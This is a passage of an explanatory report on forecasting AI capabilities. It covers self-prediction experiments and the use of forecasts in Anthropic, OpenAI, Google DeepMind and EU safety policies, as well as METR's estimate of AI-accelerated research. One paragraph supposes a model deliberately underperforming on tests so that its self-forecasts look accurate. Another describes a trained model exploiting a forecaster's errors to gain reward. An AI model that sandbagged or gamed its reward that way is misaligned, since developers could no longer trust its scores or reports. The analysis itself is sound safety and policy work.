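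Researchers also want to know which of two ideas will work better before they try either. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked models which method did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of the 1,585 test pairs, and on 77% after fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

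Part of that gain may come from greater consistency. Wen and colleagues asked the model about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if its choice changed. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so the original model's 51.9% could reflect some knowledge that it applied inconsistently. Fine-tuning improved the older GPT-3.5 much less, from 45.0% to 53.7%.

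In a small comparison with human experts, on 45 pairs about language processing, a system that combined the fine-tuned model with a search for related papers was right 29 times. A majority vote of five experts was right 22 times. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised the experts' score to 27.

Records of earlier experiments are useful here too. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested predictions of changes to training and inference against more than 2,600 experiments, which had used over 171,000 GPU-hours. Providing the results of earlier experiments raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. This could help more than switching to a different language model or having the same one reason for longer. A large AI company has far more such records than anyone outside it, so it can probably forecast its own experiments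 better than outsiders can, whichever model it uses.

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*. They gave GPT-5 descriptions of tests and set-ups from research papers, without names or results, and asked it to predict the scores. On results from 2025, it was off by 14.8 percentage points on average, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the mean. In a small trial, seven doctoral students were off by 19.6 points on a sample where guessing the mean was off by 21.7.

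GPT-5 was better at ranking parts of a test by difficulty than at predicting scores. The scores were those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which already existed and whose abilities many papers had described. So Park and colleagues showed that a model can judge how hard a new test will be for a familiar system. Forecasting a new system's scores requires knowing how much better that system will be, which can't be learned from a description of the test.

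### Does it help to be the model in question?

A model predicting how training will change it might have an advantage over an outsider with the same logs, because only the model can draw on its own weights. Chen, Lee and colleagues tried this kind of prediction for misbehaviour. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured whether each of 16 faults, such as flattery or deception, became significantly more common. They asked forecasters to predict each result given the fault, a sample of the data and a description of the model. In one version, the forecaster was the model about to be trained.

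Those self-forecasts were worse than chance, with an AUROC below 0.5. Outside models, including some of the most capable of 2026, did little better when asked directly, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65. A simple statistical formula worked, with an AUROC of 0.80. It combined four numbers: how strongly an AI reader rated the data as pushing towards the fault in question, how broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour in general, how often the fault had appeared in earlier training runs, and how often the untrained model already showed it. The dataset mattered more than the model, and most of the information the formula used about the dataset was available to an outsider.

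This is only weak evidence against self-knowledge. The models that forecast themselves were generally less capable than the outside forecasters, so they may have failed because they were poor forecasters of any model. To separate the two explanations, researchers could copy the design Binder and colleagues used, giving two similar models identical logs and asking each to forecast both models' scores after training. If each were better at forecasting itself, that would be evidence of self-knowledge. In the closest existing experiments, by Blandfort and Pawar, a separate analyst instead predicted a model's behaviour better than the model did from the same records.

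It is also unclear what a model could know that would help forecast its later abilities. These depend on its present weights, the training data and the training method. A model uses its weights to answer a question, but it does not calculate how training would change them. A developer with a copy of the model can do that calculation separately, using the training data, without asking the model anything.

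Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, did something close to this. They start from the fact that current scores can't fully determine how a model will respond to training. Suppose two models have identical scores, but the same training would raise one by ten points and the other by two. Any forecast based only on the scores has to be at least four points wrong for one of them. The researchers therefore measured the response itself on a small scale:

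1. Make four copies of a model and give each a very short training session of eight steps and 32 examples, on an artificial task such as combining rows of a table.
2. Record how each session changes the model's loss in maths, code, science, reading and general text. This gives 20 numbers.
3. Use results from other model families to learn how these 20 numbers relate to the effect of training on real maths, code, science or reading problems.
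4. Predict that effect for a model from a family that played no part in step 3.

Across the three model families that the researchers used to develop the method, its squared error was 39% lower than that of forecasts based on current scores. They then fixed their predictions for two more families, GLM and Granite, before running the further training. For these two, the error was 71% to 78% lower, depending on the family and the version of the method. However, one version consistently predicted the wrong direction of change for GLM's science training.

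These predictions are unusually relevant because they were registered and concern how training changes a model, but they cover only eight training steps on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Frontier developers need to know what thousands of steps of reinforcement learning will do, and a model's response to eight steps may be a poor guide to that.

Outsiders can also forecast a model's behaviour by examining its internal activity. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method for predicting unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning from the activity that the training data produce in the model. The researchers tested it on the Qwen and Gemma models, whose weights are public. Having access to a model seems to help much more in forecasting its behaviour than being that model does.

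### A moving target

If a model predicts its own behavior poorly, a developer could train it to do better. But that training changes the model's weights, so the model may no longer behave as it learned to predict. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems and a developer trains it to give that figure. If the training also lowers its success rate to 35%, the figure will be wrong when training ends.

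Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict that behaviour, but what they learned did not transfer to other kinds of test. The behaviour also shifted during fine-tuning, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before it. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Further rounds of measuring and retraining might produce a prediction that stays true after the model is trained on it, just as repeated public forecasts can become stable when people react to them only mildly. But by then the developer would have measured the model so often that the model's prediction would add little.

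A model's predictions about itself can keep up with some of the changes caused by further training. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, though nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour. The researchers asked for these predictions after the second round of training, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o could have predicted the changes beforehand.

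The simplest way around the problem is to use two copies of the model. The developer trains one to make forecasts and leaves the other alone until its real training begins, so learning to forecast doesn't change the model being forecast. With this method, the model no longer predicts its own performance. It is logically possible for a model to predict its own test score, but there is little evidence that self-prediction helps much in forecasting a model's abilities.

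### When a forecast steers the training

A developer might use a model's forecasts to choose the data for its next round of training, or to decide whether to go ahead with it. Errors in the forecasts would then affect what the model becomes. No experiment seems to have tested this with a model that forecasts itself, but *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed how it can go wrong with a separate forecaster.

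Researchers wanted to train a model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose better ways of training small language models. Reinforcement learning would require scoring about 25,600 proposals, and they estimated that running them all would cost over $16 million. Instead, they had GPT-6 Sol, whose weights stayed fixed, use the results of 100 real experiments to predict how much each proposal would help. Qwen earned a reward for proposals that GPT-6 Sol predicted would help a lot.

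After Qwen had trained for 16 steps, GPT-6 Sol could tell which of two of its proposals was better 72% of the time. After 128 steps, GPT-6 Sol was right only 37% of the time, worse than chance. GPT-6 Sol stayed the same throughout, but training rewarded Qwen for whatever GPT-6 Sol rated highly, so proposals that it overrated became more common. For example, GPT-6 Sol predicted that a change to the training algorithm would help one type of model, when in fact it did harm. Qwen included that change in 30% of its proposals for that type of model at first, and in 79% later.

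To correct this, Lin and colleagues paused the training several times, ran the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest at that point, and added the real results to its records. With these checks, its accuracy was still 61% after 128 steps, and the share of proposals with the harmful change fell to 8%. Running randomly chosen proposals instead worked less well, because the errors that matter most are in the forecasts about to be used in training.

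A model that forecasts its own test scores could have an incentive to underperform if its developer rewards it for accurate forecasts. Suppose it predicts a score of 50% but could reach 70%. It would get more reward by answering some questions wrong on purpose, which would make its forecasts look accurate while its scores understated what it could do. To guard against this, a developer could hide the forecast from the model that takes the test and reward that model only for its score.

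Forecasts are also harder to check against actual training results for frontier models. Lin and colleagues needed 136 extra training runs to keep their forecaster accurate, which was practical because the models were small. A company that trains a few frontier models a year would have to check its forecaster on smaller models, then assume that the forecasts hold at a scale where it has hardly any results to compare them with.

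## What do company safety policies use forecasts for?

A company that trains only a few frontier models a year has little to check its forecasts against, but its safety policy may depend on them. Most of these policies rest on conditional, or if-then, commitments, as Anthropic (2026) called them when it announced the third version of its own policy. These commitments require a company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the company must reliably block such help and protect the model's weights from theft.

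Holden Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Under an if-then rule, a company tests each model and acts on the result. It still has to predict, well in advance, roughly when a model will reach the threshold, because safeguards take much longer to build than tests take to run. Anthropic was already preparing its next set of safeguards when it published its policy in September 2023, and it switched them on in May 2025, 20 months later. A company that waits for a bad test result before starting work must either stop while it builds the safeguards or carry on without them.

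The company also needs a forecast to cover the time between tests. Thorough tests take weeks, and training usually continues in the meantime. A result showing that a model is safe today is useful only if the model won't become dangerous before the next round of tests.

### A buffer measured in compute

Anthropic named its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 covered the next level of danger. Anthropic (2023) pointed out a weakness in this comparison. The germs that need the highest biosafety level already exist, but nobody had built the models that would need the higher ASLs. Anthropic therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any model that needed ASL-3.

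To keep its models from crossing a threshold between tests, Anthropic promised to test them after every 4-fold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also designed the tests with the aim of a 6-fold safety buffer, so that a model would fail with a sixth of the effective compute it would need to become dangerous.

Let T be the effective compute at which the danger begins. The test then gives its warning at T/6. In the worst case, a model is just below T/6 at one test, so nothing happens, and the next test comes at

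4 × T/6 = 2T/3.

The model now triggers the warning, and its effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous. That leaves some time to finish the tests while training continues.

How much time depends on the speed of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of g a year, then growth by a factor of m takes

12 × ln m / ln g months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which training compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, which is two years' growth at the original rate.

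| Growth in effective compute per year | 4-fold testing interval | 6-fold safety buffer | Time left for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |

The real growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's 80% interval for improvements in methods alone is 2-fold to 50-fold a year. If compute also triples each year, the 4-fold interval could last between 3.3 and 9.3 months.

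Setting the interval in effective compute avoids some of this uncertainty because tests come sooner when progress is faster, so Anthropic didn't have to predict the speed of progress to schedule them. It did have to measure effective compute, which it planned to do with measures such as loss on a test set. Loss misses much of what happens after pretraining, so Anthropic also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

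The times in the table also assume smooth growth, but effective compute can rise much faster during a single training run. Suppose a company trains a model with 16 times the effective compute of its last one, at a constant rate over 100 days. The new model passes 4 times the old model's effective compute on day 25 and 6 times on day 38, which leaves less than two weeks for testing. A partly trained model is also hard to test, because it hasn't yet had the fine-tuning that would show what it can do.

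A new training method could use up the whole buffer at once. A gain like the 9-fold one Epoch AI estimated between GPT-4o and o1 would take a model from just below the warning level to 1.5 times the dangerous level. The 2023 policy partly allowed for this by counting a model as dangerous if post-training costing less than 1% of the original training would make it so, but it included only techniques Anthropic already knew about.

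If a test gave a warning and the next safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. It could resume if the test proved too cautious, but only after writing a better one. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training could not resume until the safeguards were ready. If it was past that level, Anthropic would restrict access to the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

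Forecasts of a model's abilities had a much smaller official role. Anthropic promised to make them before each training run, including the chance of reaching the next AI Safety Level (ASL). They were meant only to inform its executives and board, and nothing in the policy depended on their results.

### Why the buffer went

Anthropic's buffer required another kind of forecast. For a test to give warning at a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, someone has to know roughly what that level is. That means predicting when a dangerous ability will appear across a 6-fold increase, while the most Snell and colleagues managed with ordinary tests was 4.3-fold.

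After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6-fold buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough guesses instead. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. It also found that some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

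The second version of the policy, in October 2024, dropped the 6-fold figure. It kept the 4-fold interval but extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter deadline had forced staff to rush. The extra time probably improved each round of tests, but it also gave people twice as long to find new ways of using a model that Anthropic had already tested.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment to work out how people might misuse a model, test whether the model had the necessary skills, try hard to elicit those skills, and forecast how much the results would improve with more training and elicitation before the next full assessment. Anthropic also had to leave a safety margin in case somebody stole the model and improved it in the months after testing. It called these later effects very difficult to estimate, described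 its forecasts as informal, and said it aimed to make them good enough to rely on.

This version depended less on accurate forecasts than the first one because Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The company switched on ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could not show this. Under such a rule, a poor forecast leads to extra safeguards, provided the company is honest about how poor the forecast is. If a model came out only just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual 4-fold increase in effective compute until the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

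Anthropic also used an easier ability as an early warning of a harder one. It could rule out that a model was able to automate AI research by showing that the model couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Outsiders could roughly track progress towards this checkpoint with METR's time horizons. Such a checkpoint is useful only if models reach it well before they gain the dangerous ability, and it stops helping once they have passed it. By February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior researcher, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like.

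### Version 3

That month Anthropic replaced the policy with a very different one. The first of its three main reasons was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, even with the model available to test. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous. It noted that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

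This is also a serious problem for forecasting, because a prediction that the next model will cross a threshold can't be scored if nobody can agree afterwards whether it did. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk ASL-3 guards against was high.

The other two reasons were that governments had acted slowly and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains that the old policy implied Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers once models reached the next thresholds. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security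 so heavily that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either while its rivals carried on.

In this case a forecast worked as intended. The company learned from it, about two years ahead, that the safeguards would probably not be ready, and responded by changing the rule. Better forecasting would not have helped much, because the problem was the cost of the safeguards and the behaviour of competitors.

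Karnofsky argues more generally that a binding commitment helps if the company has foreseen the future well enough to commit to the right thing, but otherwise can force it to spend effort on the wrong safeguards. A company that writes an if-then rule is therefore also predicting that the stated response will still make sense when the condition comes true. The 2023 policy relied on predictions about both what models might do and what the best response would be, and the second may be harder to get right.

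In the July 2026 version of its safety policy, Anthropic states that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or on which safeguards the model will then need. It therefore asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic has promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, but the stronger safeguards for later thresholds are now mostly recommendations for the whole industry. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models' capabilities, the dangers, the safeguards and its reasons for going ahead.

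Anthropic's policy no longer sets a testing interval in effective compute. Six months can pass between Risk Reports. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, it triples in that time, so the reports come more often than the old 4-fold rule would have required. But if it grows 81-fold a year, it rises 9-fold in six months, which is more than the old interval and the old buffer. Anthropic partly makes up for this with extra reports. It must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30-day deadline starts when Anthropic notices the greater risk, so it depends on the quality of the company's internal testing.

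Version 3 also requires a new kind of forecast, about other companies. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It makes a similar promise for the case where all the relevant competitors can show strong safety measures. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Predicting rivals' models is even harder than predicting its own, because it doesn't know their training plans.

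### Was it a promise?

Critics argue that Anthropic broke a commitment that people had relied on. The 2023 text supports them, because in it Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever its safeguards fell behind, and made an exception for reckless competitors only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund explain in a footnote that the 2024 version widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The defence that the promise was always conditional therefore fits the 2024 text much better than the original. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself.

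In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi's main objection is that the new policy doesn't require anything to happen before Anthropic can release a model. Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety, but it decides for itself whether the argument is strong. The blogger also worries that the company will no longer keep itself financially and practically able to pause, and so may not consider pausing.

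Williams and Freund began with a similar view and became more positive. They still think that dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company won't keep. They also think the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would be so serious, and that the company can be more candid in a report that doesn't block anything.

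Both sides are partly right. The old numbers were probably more precise than anyone could measure, as the trouble with the 6-fold buffer showed. But they made it possible to tell when the company had broken its policy. For example, Anthropic reported that it had missed a date set in the policy by three days. Outsiders can still check whether a Risk Report appears on time, but they can't as easily check whether its argument is strong enough.

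### OpenAI's forecasts as a trigger

When OpenAI (2023) introduced its first Preparedness Framework, it described a process to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach, and published a separate document explaining how it complies with Californian and European rules.

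OpenAI's framework uses forecasts in three places. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI must choose a version to test during development. If a system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", OpenAI must start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding. The framework also calls for extreme caution with models that have reached the Critical level or "are forecasted to reach" it.

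OpenAI therefore gave forecasts more official weight than Anthropic did in 2023, when Anthropic used them only to inform its board. But OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how to make the forecasts, what probability counts as "likely" or how far ahead to look, and it sets no fixed interval for testing. Nobody outside OpenAI could show that the company had started too late unless it published the forecast.

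The framework's hardest public test came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A Critical model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It tightened security, began to monitor all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new standard.

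OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, it quickly specified stricter controls and stopped the work that fell short of them, while some training and testing of Astra continued. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the Critical level and whether the new controls were adequate.

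Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many of Astra's other tasks were waiting to move to more secure systems. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI was responding both to Astra and to a security incident involving Hugging Face.

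Neither announcement mentions an earlier forecast that Astra might reach Critical. If OpenAI had one, it did not lead the company to finish the safeguards in time. OpenAI had done better with biology, setting out its preparations in June 2025 while its models were still approaching the High threshold.

### Google DeepMind and the EU

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework centers on tests the company calls early-warning evaluations, which should raise an alert when a model might reach a critical level of ability before the next round of testing. The first version, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every 6-fold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, a 6-fold increase takes 9.8 months. To be safe, the alert must come while the model is still more than a 6-fold increase away from the critical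 level, so it depends on the same long-range prediction that Anthropic could not make with confidence.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, from July 2025, comes closest to requiring a real forecast. Companies can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions. Companies must also choose points, such as amounts of compute or time, at which they will run lighter tests between full assessments.

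| Policy | What the company has to forecast | What the forecast is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A model's abilities before each training run | Informing executives and the board |
| Anthropic, 2025 | How much test results will improve before the next full round | Showing that a model is far enough below a threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether competitors will soon have a model that could automate AI research | Deciding whether the promise to delay applies |
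| OpenAI, 2025 | Whether a model is likely to cross a threshold | Starting work on safeguards and testing during development |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Whether a model could reach a critical level before the next test | Setting the level at which a test raises an alert |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | When the company will have a model in a higher risk tier | Planning safeguards |

Only the EU's version calls for a forecast of when a more dangerous model will arrive. Anthropic's 2023 and 2025 versions called for forecasts of how likely certain results were, but the 2023 version treated them as non-binding and the 2025 version described them as informal. None of the six sets an accuracy standard for the forecasts.

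### How accurate does the forecast have to be?

A company can decide when to start work on safeguards with quite a rough forecast. Let p be the chance that a model will cross the threshold before safeguards could be ready if work started later. If preparing too early costs C and being caught unprepared costs L, it makes sense to start now when

p > C/L.

Suppose unnecessary preparation would cost $100 million and being unprepared would cost $1 billion. The company should then start preparing as soon as p passes 10%, so a forecaster who puts p at 20% and one who puts it at 60% can still agree on what to do.

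The forecast has to cover the time it takes to build safeguards. Anthropic spent 20 months getting ASL-3 ready. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, it would grow about 39-fold in that time, and a 6-fold buffer would last less than 10 months. A company that began building its safeguards only when an early-warning test was triggered would therefore finish about ten months late, even if the buffer were exactly the right size.

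Companies can set testing intervals without an accurate forecast if they leave a wide enough margin, but a wide margin means introducing safeguards early. If growth is 9-fold a year, a buffer large enough for a 100-fold jump, the top of Epoch AI's range for reasoning training, would put safeguards in place about 25 months before they were needed. That might be acceptable for better security around the model weights, which is useful anyway, but it is much harder to justify for filters that block the work of legitimate biologists.

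Deciding that a model needs no further safeguards requires a more accurate forecast, because the decision may be impossible to reverse. A company can test the model again in six months if it still controls the weights. If somebody has stolen the weights, or the company has published them, other people can keep improving the model with techniques discovered after the test. The headroom then has to cover every later discovery, and no forecast of elicitation extends that far ahead.

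A decision to halt demands the most from a forecast, because a mistake in either direction can do serious harm. If the forecast is too low, the company trains a model that it can't protect, and may have to stop suddenly and rebuild its systems, as OpenAI did in August. In the worst case, it learns of the mistake from an attack. If the forecast is too high, the company loses time and money while less careful rivals catch up. Karnofsky fears that a company that stopped alone, on ambiguous evidence, would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm, making the next warning less believable.

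Even safeguards that turn out to be useful can take effort away from better ones. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's ASL-3 work, which concentrated on stopping anyone from copying the model weights, may have displaced many small, dull improvements to general security.

Most forecasts of AI progress since 2021 have been too low, so a company that takes the middle of its experts' range as its planning date will probably be late. Planning for the early end of the range would be safer, at least for safeguards whose burden is small compared with the harm.

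The company that makes the forecast also pays for the safeguards, which gives it a reason to forecast too low. If a forecast of 50% would stop a training run worth billions of dollars, the company's forecasters will be under strong pressure to arrive at 40%. Nobody could detect the change from a single outcome. An outside forecaster with access to the same test results would have less reason to lower the number, but no company's policy gives an outside forecaster the power to stop a run.

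## What happens to forecasts when AI speeds up AI research?

Forecasting gets harder for outsiders and companies alike once models help to build their successors. Extending a trend works only if the causes of past progress continue to drive it at about the same pace. But AI companies now use their best models to write code, set up experiments and analyse results, so a better model can make the next one arrive sooner. Forecasters then have to predict how the rate of progress will change, which depends on the same abilities they are trying to forecast.

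Staff at these companies use the models a great deal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The figure is also weak evidence of how much faster the models themselves improve.

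### A threshold set as a rate of progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for automated AI research, and under version 3.4, from July 2026, there are two ways to cross it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or progress could accelerate dramatically, which Anthropic defines by three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI.
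- The pace is also at least double the fastest that Anthropic sustained, over three or more model generations, before AI contributed much.
- Automated research is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is much harder than doubling each researcher's output.

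Anthropic can look up its fastest earlier pace, but it can't measure what would have happened without AI, because nobody can rerun the year without it. Suppose an index of capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 18. The same 18-point rise could mean that AI has more than doubled the pace, if the index would have risen by only 8 points without AI, or that AI has added less than a third, if it would have risen by 14.

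Anthropic revised the threshold in July partly because of a related puzzle. Other sources of progress might decline while AI compensated for them, so that progress was much faster than it would have been without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, since the existing trend might continue. A company could therefore depend on AI for most of its progress without crossing it. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace, but admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

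The threshold is also a forecast because it depends on what Anthropic "expects", so Anthropic could cross it before progress had actually doubled. Crossing it has at least one firm consequence, which is that Anthropic must have an outside expert review the full Risk Report on such a model if the published version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk.

### The August estimate

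Anthropic's evidence on this question was weak at first. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February Risk Report, which relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests.

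In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applied the new threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products and systems. In the public version of the report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than twofold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No one can measure the speed-up precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the public statement made the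 result sound much clearer than it was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic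 gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. METR found that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

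Someone who had extended the old trend in October 2025 would have fallen behind quickly. After t years of progress at s times the old rate, models are where the old trend would have put them after s × t years, so the forecast is

(s − 1) × t

years behind. One year at 1.9 times the old rate leaves it 0.9 years behind.

| Analysis | Speed-up | How far an old-trend forecast is behind after a year |
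|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 0.1 years |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 0.4 years |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 0.9 years (0.5 to 1.8) |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 1.9 years |

The delay matters for safeguards. Anthropic needed 20 months to prepare its ASL-3 protections. At 1.9 times the old rate of progress, models would improve as much in that time as they previously did in 38 months.

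The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty than the 95% interval, which Brinsa explains covers only errors in each model's score. The estimate moved across the wider range when METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test tasks were, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The figure for all developers may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

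METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. But METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

Readers can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. So Anthropic forecasts its future models, and METR saw some of those forecasts, but the public won't be able to check their accuracy. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check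 of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

Even without redactions, outsiders who track only public releases may notice an acceleration a model generation late. METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, and those models were important evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace. With the unreleased models included, a lasting change looks more likely. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had no plans to release one of its strongest models (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

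### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

In the week of METR's report, Anthropic said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already met it, because progress was about twice as fast as before and AI was probably the main cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

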